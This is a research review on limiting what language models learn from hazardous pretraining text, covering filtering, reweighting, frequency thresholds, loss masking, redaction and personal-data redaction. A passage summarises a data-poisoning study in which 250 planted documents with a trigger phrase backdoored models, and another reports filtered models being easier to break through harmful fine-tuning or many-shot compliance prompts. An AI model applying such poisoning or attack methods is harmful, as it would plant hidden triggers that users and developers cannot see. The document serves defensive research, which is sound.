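In 2022, before training the image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI dropped violent and sexual images from the training set. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company set the filters to catch nearly all the bad images, because teaching a model more later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. OpenAI also tested the filters on an earlier model, using the prompt "a ceo". The version trained on unfiltered images produced more men than women, and the version trained on filtered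 images produced men almost exclusively. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14%, and of "man" by only 6%.

OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that an image is from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of

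$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Images of a kind that the filter often removes make up a larger share of the unfiltered set than of the filtered set, so their $p$ is high. An image with $p = 0.8$ has a weight of 4, so it counts four times in training. OpenAI used a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that had become too rare. After reweighting, both words were within 1% of their original frequency.

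Filters for technical hazards probably don't produce the same gender skew, since it comes largely from sexual content. But any filter removes some of whatever tends to appear alongside the flagged material. O'Brien and colleagues' filters, for example, removed some ordinary writing about the Covid pandemic. Their classifier also wrongly flagged translation exercises, and they suspect this happened because it was trained only on English.

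However, reweighting is riskier for hazardous knowledge than for images of people, because the documents that most resemble the dropped ones include the hazardous documents that the classifier missed. In the earlier example of a million documents, dropping 2,000 flagged documents left 100 hazardous ones. If each of those received a weight of 4, the total weight on hazardous text would rise from 100 to 400, undoing much of the benefit of dropping. A developer could reduce this risk by upweighting only documents that a second, more accurate classifier has cleared.

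### Can a model avoid what it has never seen?

Removing toxic text from training data can also make models worse at classifying text as toxic, as Longpre and colleagues found in work cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier. This matters to anyone who wants to use a model for moderation or relies on it to detect when a conversation turns abusive.

Models trained on cleaner text can also be easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025, one by Li and colleagues, in which developers removed toxic or other harmful text and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were worse at resisting certain hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. Both teams suspected that a model sometimes needs to "understand" harmful behaviour to avoid it.

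O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the other study. Fine-tuning on harmful examples broke the filtered model's safety training almost as easily as the unfiltered model's. Prompts that contained several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests worked much better as attacks on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one. These models are very small by current standards, but the results count against dropping documents as a way to improve behaviour.

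They count much less against dropping as a way to remove technical knowledge, which a model is unlikely to learn from ordinary text. Part of the problem might still apply, though, because recognising a dangerous question also takes some knowledge. A model trained without any text on marsh fever cannot recognise that it should refuse a question about corvaline. Rathi and Radford's model trained without medical documents had similar trouble telling medical questions from ordinary ones. This does little harm while the model is unable to answer the question. It matters more when a user pastes in a document about the cure and asks for help following it, because the model can then use the information without recognising the hazard. A company that runs the model on its own servers can screen such prompts with a separate classifier, but anyone who downloads an open-weights model can leave that classifier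 out.

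## How much less does a model learn if it sees hazardous text less often?

Giving flagged documents a weight of 0.5 halves their share of the training signal, but it may reduce the model's hazardous knowledge by much more or much less than half. Experiments with invented facts suggest that a modest cut in frequency can eliminate nearly all recall of a rare fact, while a large cut may make no difference to recall of a common one.

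### Three ways to lower a document's weight

Besides skipping flagged documents at random or scaling their loss, a developer can delete a random share of them before training and leave the rest at full weight. Skipped documents are chosen again on each pass through the corpus, so a document skipped on one pass may appear in the next, but a deleted document never appears.

All three methods have the same average effect on a single training step. If $g$ is the gradient of a document's loss (the direction and size of the change it would make to the parameters) and $w$ is the weight, the document's expected contribution is $w\,g$. Skipping contributes $g$ with probability $w$ and otherwise nothing, scaling contributes $w\,g$ every time, and deletion contributes $w\,g$ on average over the random choice of which documents to delete.

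Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that sampling and loss scaling are equivalent when each step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, and they found that loss scaling then makes the steps noisier. In their translation experiments, models learned a rare language faster with sampling, though both methods reached the same loss in the end. The difference matters less for downweighting hazardous text, because they were raising the weight of rare data, which puts very large weights on a few examples. By their formula, cutting the weight of 0.1% of a corpus to 0.25 would raise the variance of the steps by less than 0.1%.

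The bigger difference is in what happens to a particular fact. Here is what a weight of 0.25 does to a fact that appears in only one document, if training makes eight passes over the corpus:

| Method | What the model sees | Chance that it never sees the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping at random on each pass | The document twice, on average | 10% |
| Scaling the loss | The document eight times, at a quarter of the loss | 0% |
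| Deleting a random share beforehand | The document eight times or not at all | 75% |

With only one pass over the data, skipping and deletion are the same. They also have similar effects on a fact that appears in many documents. If 40 documents contain the cure for marsh fever, random deletion leaves about ten of them, and the chance that it removes all 40 is about 1 in 100,000. Random deletion can therefore keep a model from learning a fact with a single source, but it only makes a widely repeated fact rarer.

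A hazard weight also multiplies any weight the document already has. The corpus that Minder and colleagues used repeats higher-quality documents up to seven times, so a hazard weight of 0.25 would leave a top-quality document with a total weight of 1.75.

### Invented people in real web text

The most useful evidence on frequency comes from work unrelated to hazards. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these details into short biographies, shuffling the sentences and varying the wording each time, and mixed the biographies into ordinary web text. They then gave the trained model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match, which guessing would produce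 about 0.4% of the time.

When biographies of 1.28 million people made up 30% or less of the training tokens, models with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from them. The models recalled about 80% when the share was 40%.

One of their comparisons separates how often a fact appears from how many times it appears in total. They trained 70-million-parameter models on 320,000 people and made the runs with lower ratios longer, so that every model saw each person about 400 times:

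| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | 87% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | 40% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | 0.5% |

Halving the ratio roughly halved recall, and halving it again to 0.2 brought recall close to zero. Recall stayed there with further training at that ratio, even after the small model had seen each person about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues ran most settings only once because of the cost. But when they repeated one set of 70-million-parameter runs with three random seeds, the jump appeared every time, and they found similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Models that learned to calculate the slope of a line from examples in the training text showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to facts about people.

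### Why a model might skip a rare fact

Gu and colleagues explain this with the knapsack problem, the puzzle of choosing what to pack when space is limited. A model's capacity $M$ is limited and grows with its number of parameters. Training reduces the average loss over all the text, so an ideal model would use each bit of capacity wherever it reduces that loss the most.

Storing one bit of a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to $f$, the frequency with which the fact comes up. The alternative is to use that bit on general patterns in web text. Larger models predict web text better, but with diminishing returns, and the loss roughly follows

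$$L(M) = C + A\,M^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The benefit of one more unit of capacity is the slope of this curve, $A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A fact is worth storing only if $f$ is larger than that, so the threshold frequency, at which a model starts to learn a fact, is

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

A larger model has already captured more of the common patterns, so using more capacity on them helps less, and storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. Recall of the invented people jumped at about the same point for all of them because they all appeared equally often. Facts in a real corpus appear at many different frequencies, so they would cross the threshold at different points. A developer who lowered the weight on real hazardous text would therefore probably see a gradual decline on a broad test, even if individual facts disappeared abruptly.

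To check the formula, Gu and colleagues split 10,000 invented people into 100 groups that appeared in the training data at different frequencies. For each model size, they found the most frequent group on which recall fell below 80%. The frequency of that group was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how loss on web text changed with model size, which was close but somewhat too high.

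They also tested publicly available models on questions about real facts, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each fact appears online. Larger models again knew facts that were less popular, but the relationship was loose. When they used this relationship to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. The formula is better for showing the direction of the effect than for choosing an exact weight.

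### A safe weight for one model may not be safe for the next

If the threshold frequency falls with model size $M$ as $M^{-1.152}$, a larger model can offset a lower weight. A model about 7.4 times as large ($10^{1/1.152}$) would offset a tenfold cut in frequency. With the theoretical exponent of 1.283, the factor is about 6.

| Weight on every copy of a fact | Increase in model size that offsets it (exponent 1.152) | Same, with exponent 1.283 |
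|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 6.0 times |
| 0.01 | 54 times | 36 times |

Suppose the dose of corvaline appears 400 times per billion documents, and a 1-billion-parameter model needs 100 appearances per billion to learn it (both numbers are invented). A weight of 0.1 reduces the frequency to 40, so the model doesn't learn the dose. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the threshold falls to about 7, so the model learns the dose even at a frequency of 40. The developer would need a weight below 0.018 to prevent this, and below about 0.0012 at 100 billion parameters, which is very close to dropping the documents.

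Developers often release models of several sizes trained on similar data, so they would need a different weight for each. They might also choose a weight by experimenting on a small model, but Gu and colleagues warn that such experiments can give little or no indication of what a larger model will learn. In this case, the small model would make a weight look safer than it would be for the larger one.

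Dropping has a similar problem, because a classifier that finds 90% of the hazardous documents leaves the other 10% at full weight. If its misses are spread evenly over the facts, this also cuts the frequency of each fact tenfold. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering did more damage to larger protein models. Larger models may still learn more from what a filter misses, because a model can do so and still fall further behind one trained on everything.

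The best method of downweighting also depends on how far above the threshold the facts start. Suppose 1,000 hazardous facts each appear in a single document, which is repeated in training often enough to put the fact at twice the threshold frequency. Skipping each document with 75% probability on each pass (a weight of 0.25) puts every fact at half the threshold, so the model learns almost none of them. Deleting a random three-quarters of the documents leaves 250 facts at twice the threshold, and the model learns those. If the facts start at eight times the threshold, deletion works better, because skipping leaves all 1,000 facts at twice the threshold while deletion still removes 750. Loss scaling should behave like skipping, since the argument depends only on how much each fact contributes to the total loss, but Gu and colleagues didn't test it.

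So downweighting can do better than a linear compromise if it pushes hazardous facts below the threshold for learning while the harmless facts in the flagged documents stay above it. This could happen when the harmless facts also appear often in unflagged text. A later section covers when this makes an intermediate weight the best choice.

### Less text, more recall

Gu and colleagues used the threshold to make models learn more, but two of their results point to problems for anyone trying to limit what a model learns.

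The first came from random deletion. With 1.28 million people and a mixing ratio of 0.2, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing. They then removed some of the people at random but kept the ratio at 0.2, so the remaining people appeared more often:

| Share of people kept | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

The scores appear to count the removed people as well, so removing three-quarters of the facts allowed the model in the last row to learn about nearly everyone who remained.

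*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes domain reweighting as deciding how much of each domain to sample. A developer who fixes the share of virology text and then deletes a random half of the flagged virology documents will accidentally make the training program repeat the remaining ones more often to fill the quota. To avoid this, the developer can let the share fall or fill the gap with different documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

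Second, adding short restatements of facts can increase how many of them a model learns. Gu and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people, with ten paraphrases of each, and mixed them into web text so that they made up about 10% of the training text. They then added one-line summaries giving only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the combined share of biographies and summaries the same. When the summaries amounted to 10% of the biographies' own tokens, or about 1% of all the training text, each fact appeared roughly twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30% of the biographies' tokens, each fact appeared roughly three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many.

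Applied in reverse, this result is the best evidence that downweighting could work unusually well. Cutting the frequency of those facts to a third would remove about 95% of what the model learned, compared with 67% if the effect were proportional. But the result applies to one small model and to facts near its threshold.

It also shows that compact text can easily undo the effect of a lower weight. Halving the weight of a long article on marsh fever achieves little if a table of drugs and doses elsewhere in the corpus keeps its full weight. Such a table takes up few tokens, and a classifier trained on articles might miss it. If a developer gives a flagged page a low weight, any lists or question-and-answer pairs generated from that page need a low weight too.

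### Can 250 documents be enough?

The threshold depends on a fact's share of the training text, but research on data poisoning seems to show that only the number of documents matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish, to test whether models would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

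In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share, so the earlier result wasn't only due to larger models needing less poisoned text.

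These findings may still be compatible with a threshold, partly because Souly and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size $M$. The frequency of a fixed number of documents therefore falls as $1/M$, while the threshold falls slightly faster, as $1/M^{1.152}$. If 250 documents were just enough for the 600-million-parameter model, about 160 would be enough for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500, so they couldn't have seen that difference.

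The planted documents were also probably well above the threshold. In the biography experiments, the 410-million-parameter model started to recall people at about three appearances per billion tokens. Scaling that by the measured exponent gives roughly 2 per billion for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.06 for a 13-billion-parameter one. The 250 planted documents appeared about 21 times per billion tokens in the smaller model's training text and once per billion in the larger model's, which is at least ten times the threshold in both cases. The comparison is very rough, because learning a backdoor is different from learning a biographical fact. By the same estimate, 100 documents would also have been above the threshold, but they failed to produce a backdoor. A model may therefore need both a high enough frequency and enough total exposures to learn something.

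That would make light downweighting less effective against common hazardous facts, because a fact far above the threshold can lose most of its copies and still have enough left. In the earlier example with 1,000 hazardous documents, a weight of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 550. But the threshold of 250 doesn't apply to hazardous text in general, because every planted document taught the same simple behaviour, while 1,000 web pages on a hazardous subject would contain many different facts, most of them in only a few pages. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more examples.

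### Dilution and timing

A third set of experiments supports the view that frequency matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining text, repeating each one between 0 and 256 times. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted text. On nearly every test, the model trained on more text remembered less from the same number of copies. They also confirmed that larger models remember from fewer copies.

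Wei and colleagues, however, didn't find a clean cutoff. Some models improved on a test question after seeing it only once. This doesn't contradict the biography results, because recognising a sentence from training is easier than recalling a fact in new words. But it does mean that a model may still retain something from text it sees less often than the threshold.

They also found that the finished 1-billion-parameter model did not retain the texts if they inserted them only during the first quarter of training. It retained more when they inserted the texts only in the last quarter than when they spread them evenly. The effect of a 0.25 weight could therefore depend heavily on whether the remaining exposures come early or late.

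This suggests that moving a document to the start of training could reduce its influence without changing how often it appears. Developers tend to put technical text near the end instead. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, put extra scientific papers in the last phase, so a hazardous paper among them that their filters missed would have appeared when the model was most likely to retain it. Early placement is untested as a safeguard for hazardous knowledge, though, and Wei and colleagues caution that their basic tests may miss some of what a model has memorised.

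### Who sets weights, and has anyone tested them?

Some developers already deliberately downweight risky text. *MASCRDM* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning system in which a language model checks every training batch for bias and discrimination. Ordinary examples get a weight of 1. The system either gives a risky example a weight of 0.30 or rewrites its answer and gives it a weight of at most 0.7. The cap is meant to limit the damage from a bad rewrite.

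The system divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights in the batch, so downweighting an example has less effect when more of the batch is downweighted. In a batch of four with one example downweighted to 0.3, that example supplies 0.3 / 3.3, or 9%, of the loss instead of 25%. If all four are downweighted, each supplies 25%, the same as without downweighting. This would hardly matter in pretraining, where batches are large and hazardous documents are rare, unless a developer grouped documents by subject.

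In Zhang and colleagues' test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the checking step raised accuracy on a set of questions about social groups from 60.9% to 63.4%, but a measure of bias on the ambiguous questions got slightly worse, from 3.59 to 3.76 (zero is ideal). They tested downweighting and rewriting together, so we can't tell whether 0.30 is a good weight or whether downweighting helped. They also tested only for bias, which concerns a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge.

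No published experiment appears to have measured what a model knows after pretraining with hazardous documents at a range of weights between 0 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues removed flagged documents entirely. Rathi and Radford varied how much medical text they removed, which the next section covers, and *DETER* combines removal with suppression.

The closest test concerns offensive text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compares five ways of using a score for each segment of text during pretraining. One, reward-weighted regression, gives each segment a weight that rises exponentially with its score, so worse text counts for less. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) concludes that attaching labels to the text worked better overall than the other four methods. This is evidence against downweighting as a way to improve behaviour, but it doesn't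 show how downweighting affects technical knowledge.

Researchers could test the threshold account directly and fairly easily with a harmless stand-in such as medicine. They could train models with weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on the medical documents, then ask about facts of known frequency. If the threshold account is right, models should fail to learn each fact below a particular weight, and this threshold should be lower for larger models. Researchers would need at least three or four model sizes to measure how quickly it falls as models grow.

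## Can the hazardous passage be cut out and the rest kept?

Downweighting gives every sentence in a document the same weight, even though much of a flagged document may be harmless. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents had medical content. Medical tokens also appeared in most of the unflagged documents, and only about 23% of all documents had none. Dropping documents therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves some of the target material behind. Loss masking and redaction apply to individual tokens, so they could do better on both counts.

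### One sentence under each treatment

Take the sentence "Doctors treat scurvy with vitamin C from oranges", and suppose a classifier flags the five words from "treat" to "C". If each word is one token, the treatments work like this:

| Treatment | What the model receives | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | Doctors treat scurvy with vitamin C from oranges | Every word |
| Loss masking | Doctors treat scurvy with vitamin C from oranges | "Doctors", "from", "oranges" |
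| Redaction | Doctors ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ from oranges | "Doctors", "from", "oranges" |

As in the Harwick example, the two treatments differ only in what the model can use to predict the unflagged words. Under masking, the model can use "vitamin C" to predict "oranges", so training strengthens the link between them but never rewards the model for writing "vitamin C" after "scurvy". Under redaction, the model sees only "Doctors", five placeholders and "from" before "oranges", so it learns nothing about scurvy.

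Rathi and Radford leave the placeholders out of the loss too, so a redacted model gets no training in writing placeholders itself.

### Finding the medical tokens

Document labels are fairly easy to get, because a large language model can read a page and classify it, but labelling every token is harder. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They had other language models describe the features of a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weights model from Google, and pick out the medical ones, of which there were about 600.

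They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active (four standard deviations above the mean). They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The second step is meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter". It would matter for hazards too, because in "two grams of corvaline" the ordinary word "two" is part of the dose.

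Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus takes too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. A word like "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, depending on the words on both sides of it. They therefore trained two language models with 224 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined internal states. This classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

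Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. By that estimate, running the classifier over the corpus adds about 8% to the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model and about 0.15% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

### How much medicine is left

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on four versions of the corpus: untouched, with medical documents dropped, with medical tokens masked, and with medical tokens redacted. They then worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If a treated model trained with compute $C$ has the same medical loss as an unfiltered model trained with compute $C_b$, the slowdown is

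$$\frac{C}{C_b}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 for dropping documents and over 7,000 for redaction. It increased with model size for both.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is less extreme than it sounds, though the gap between the two treatments is still very large. They gave each model an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. That is smaller than any model in their main series, so they probably had to extrapolate the curve for unfiltered models to get the figure.

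Multiple-choice exams separate the treatments less clearly. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, all the treated models scored near chance. Written answers were more informative. Rathi and Radford used a language model to judge answers to health questions that people often search for, and it rated the token-filtered models' answers ten to twenty times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Dropping documents had a smaller effect. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the redacted model described both as kinds of low temperature. The model trained without medical documents made the same mistake, but also said that Covid can cause coughing and difficulty breathing.

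Fine-tuning can restore the knowledge in every case. Rathi and Radford compared their largest models with one treated by RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. The redacted model needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model. The masked model needed 3 times as much, and the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much. Undoing redaction therefore took roughly nine times as much text as undoing the removal of whole documents.

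*DETER* repeated this comparison with different models and found a much smaller advantage. Redaction took 1.3 to 1.5 times as much text to undo as dropping for models with 113 to 521 million parameters, and 2.2 times as much for a 1-billion-parameter model. One likely reason is that its document filter was more aggressive. It dropped 20% of all tokens to catch 99% of medical documents, whereas Rathi and Radford set their thresholds to balance precision and recall. In absolute terms, even the 1-billion-parameter redacted model recovered after only 230,000 tokens, about the length of two novels. (A later section compares both treatments with suppression, which was harder to undo than either.)

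### The cost to biology

Filtering out medical text is most likely to damage a model's grasp of biology, which is close to medicine and shares much of its vocabulary. Rathi and Radford varied their classifiers' thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each threshold. For the same loss on medical text, removing tokens consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers than dropping whole documents. On exam questions, their largest token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and about the same in other subjects.

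*DETER* is less encouraging about biology. It measured how much each treatment raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions:

| Model size | Treatment | Increase on medical answers | Increase on biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Dropping | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| 113 million | Redaction | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 1,030 million | Dropping | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| 1,030 million | Redaction | 3.04 | 1.01 |

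Redaction did more damage than dropping to both medicine and biology, and the ratio between the two stayed at about three to one. On these numbers, redaction looks stronger than dropping but no more precise. However, the table has only one threshold per treatment at each size, so it doesn't show what would have happened to biology if the developers had dropped enough documents to raise the medical loss by 3.04. Rathi and Radford's sweep makes that kind of comparison and favours redaction, so redaction is probably more precise. But the evidence comes mostly from one set of experiments, which measured how well models predict text rather than how well they answer questions.

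### Refusing a whole subject or part of it

In Rathi and Radford's refusal training, described earlier, redaction made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, and dropping documents made it harder. The masked model refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. Redaction's advantage is surprising if a model needs to know about a subject to recognise it.

Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and medical terms stand out because they are almost absent from its training text. To check this, they tested whether they could use small models' internal states to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. This worked much less well for token-filtered models than for unfiltered ones, even though the filtered models' states could be used to separate medicine from everything else.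 A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse some and answer others.

Models seem to need more knowledge to make finer distinctions. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer hazardous biology questions when a special token was present and to refuse them otherwise. They varied how much hazardous knowledge the model had by making between 30% and 100% of the training answers correct. Across 24 runs, models with more of this knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing ordinary ones (rank correlation 0.54).

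The two findings are compatible because the models had to make different distinctions. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate medicine from general requests, while Lee and colleagues' had to separate hazardous biology from harmless questions, including ordinary virology. Real hazards are usually closer to the second case. A developer who redacts hazardous virology can therefore expect the model to refuse some ordinary virology questions too.

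### What mislabelled tokens do

Redaction depends heavily on good labels. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels between medical and non-medical, then trained models on data filtered with the altered labels. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but more errors made little difference when they were already bad.

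A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of medical tokens. Flipping 5% of all labels at random raises the missed share to $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05$, or 14%, so 40% more medical text gets through. If the classifier already misses half of the medical tokens, the same flips leave the share at 50%.

Dropping whole documents also becomes less effective when the filter misses some. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the content to be removed. They deliberately left some Spanish stories in the training text and found that filtering quickly lost its effect, even when only a few remained. This is a hard test for a filter because almost any Spanish story contains the same common words and grammar, whereas a missed document about a technical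 subject may not contain the particular fact that matters.

Rathi and Radford suggest making up for bad labels by lowering the threshold. A low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and a smaller share of everything else, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. They found this pattern in models with up to 521 million parameters, though the lowest thresholds hurt performance on everything. They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, but their evidence is indirect because they tested this with their best classifier at different thresholds. When they compared classifiers of different quality, each flagging 20% of tokens, the better classifiers made better filters.

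The labels used to train a filter can be coarse. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained on these labels filtered only slightly worse than classifiers trained on finer labels. A team working on a real hazard could therefore ask experts to label sentences or documents instead of finding a sparse autoencoder with the right features.

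Filtering also has to start early. Masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training. Wei and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model forgot passages shown only in the first quarter of training, which seems to conflict with this result. But they tested particular passages, and medicine is a huge subject. A model that has already learned its basic concepts may learn more from whatever the filter misses later.

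### Recognising toxic text without writing it

A developer may actually want a model to understand flagged text. As the section on dropping explained, models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used masking to address this. They call their approach SLUNG, and it has two versions. The masked version is ordinary loss masking. The unlikelihood version adds a penalty for each flagged token,

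$$-\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. The penalty is only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, but 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9, so it mainly affects flagged words that the model would readily have written. In both versions, flagged text stays in the context.

Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model pretrained on text filtered for toxicity. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, but replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier rated 97 million of the new tokens harmless, 81 million possibly toxic and 34 million definitely toxic. The masked version masked both toxic groups. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones slightly damaged the model.

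The researchers measured recognition by fitting simple classifiers to each model's internal states and testing how well these identified toxic comments. They measured generation by scoring the toxicity of each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic text better than a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way, and produced much less of it. Training only on the harmless sentences from Reddit didn't improve recognition, so the improvement must have come from the toxic sentences. The advantages remained after the models were tuned to follow instructions.

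Masking doesn't completely prevent toxic output. The original model, which had seen none of the Reddit posts, was still the least toxic. In another experiment with up to 320 million tokens of toxic text, the masked models became somewhat more toxic as the amount grew, though much less so than the ordinarily trained ones. The unlikelihood version was worse than the masked one at predicting harmless Reddit posts (a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1, where lower is better), perhaps because the penalty pushed it away from the whole style of the site.

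### Answering questions about people it cannot name

Wang and colleagues also tested SLUNG on facts, using a public set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone and treated the authors' names as the flagged tokens. Then they asked the questions, which do contain the names:

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
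|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. The masked model almost never did, and instead began its answers with phrases like "She is best known for". It still gave about three-quarters as many fully correct answers as the ordinarily trained model, so it had learned which facts belonged to which name without being trained to write the names.

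This is what a developer wants for toxic text, since the harm is in writing it and understanding it is useful, but with a technical hazard it means the model can reveal hazardous information. Suppose a classifier flags the word "corvaline" wherever it appears but misses some of the sentences about how to use the drug. A masked model could learn to connect those instructions with the name, and a user could then get them by typing "corvaline". Redaction would remove the name from the training text, so the model could not learn that connection.

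### Can a model learn the masked text itself?

In the experiment with invented authors, the facts counted towards the loss. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, showed that a model can also learn rules from text that never counts towards the loss. They invented a task in which a string of letters goes through five rounds of translation, each with its own phrasebook. During training, they put the relevant phrasebook rules in the context but counted only the final translation towards the loss. They also left out a random 20% of the rules each time, so the model couldn't always look them up.

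After this training, a 3-billion-parameter model translated new strings perfectly without a phrasebook. It needed about a tenth as many examples as a model trained without phrasebooks. It had therefore stored the rules, even though it was never trained to predict them.

This worked only under certain conditions. Zhu and colleagues had first trained the model to use phrasebooks of this kind, and it stored a rule only if leaving the rule out made its translations worse. Most web pages aren't set up this way, but some technical writing comes fairly close. A masked description of a method might come before an unmasked worked example that depends on it, while other pages give similar examples without the method. A model would then benefit from remembering the method.

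The leak could also be hard to find. Zhu and colleagues looked for the phrasebook rules in the trained model's output probabilities and found very little trace of them. A developer who only checked whether a masked model could recite the flagged text might therefore conclude that it had learned nothing. A better test would be whether the model can do the task the text describes.

Rathi and Radford's results give a rough idea of how large the leak is in ordinary text. Their masked model answered medical questions very badly, so masking removed most of what they could measure. But restoring the masked model took only about a quarter as much fine-tuning as restoring the redacted one. For technical hazards, redaction is safer, unless the gaps it leaves turn out to seriously harm the rest of the text.

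### Redacting personal data

Developers already redact personal information. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes the open corpus of 3 trillion tokens used for OLMo. The team searched its web pages for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a page had five or fewer, they replaced each one with a placeholder that gave its type. If it had more, they dropped the page. They redacted about 0.02% of documents and dropped about 0.001%. Reddit posts are short, so they dropped every post with a match.

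It makes sense to redact pages with few phone numbers and remove pages with many. A page with one number reads well without it, but a page with hundreds is probably a directory, and redaction would leave little worth training on. Soldaini and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models to compare redaction with removal and found no difference in performance, which they expected because so few pages were affected. A developer could use a similar rule for hazardous documents, based on the share of a document's tokens that a classifier flags.

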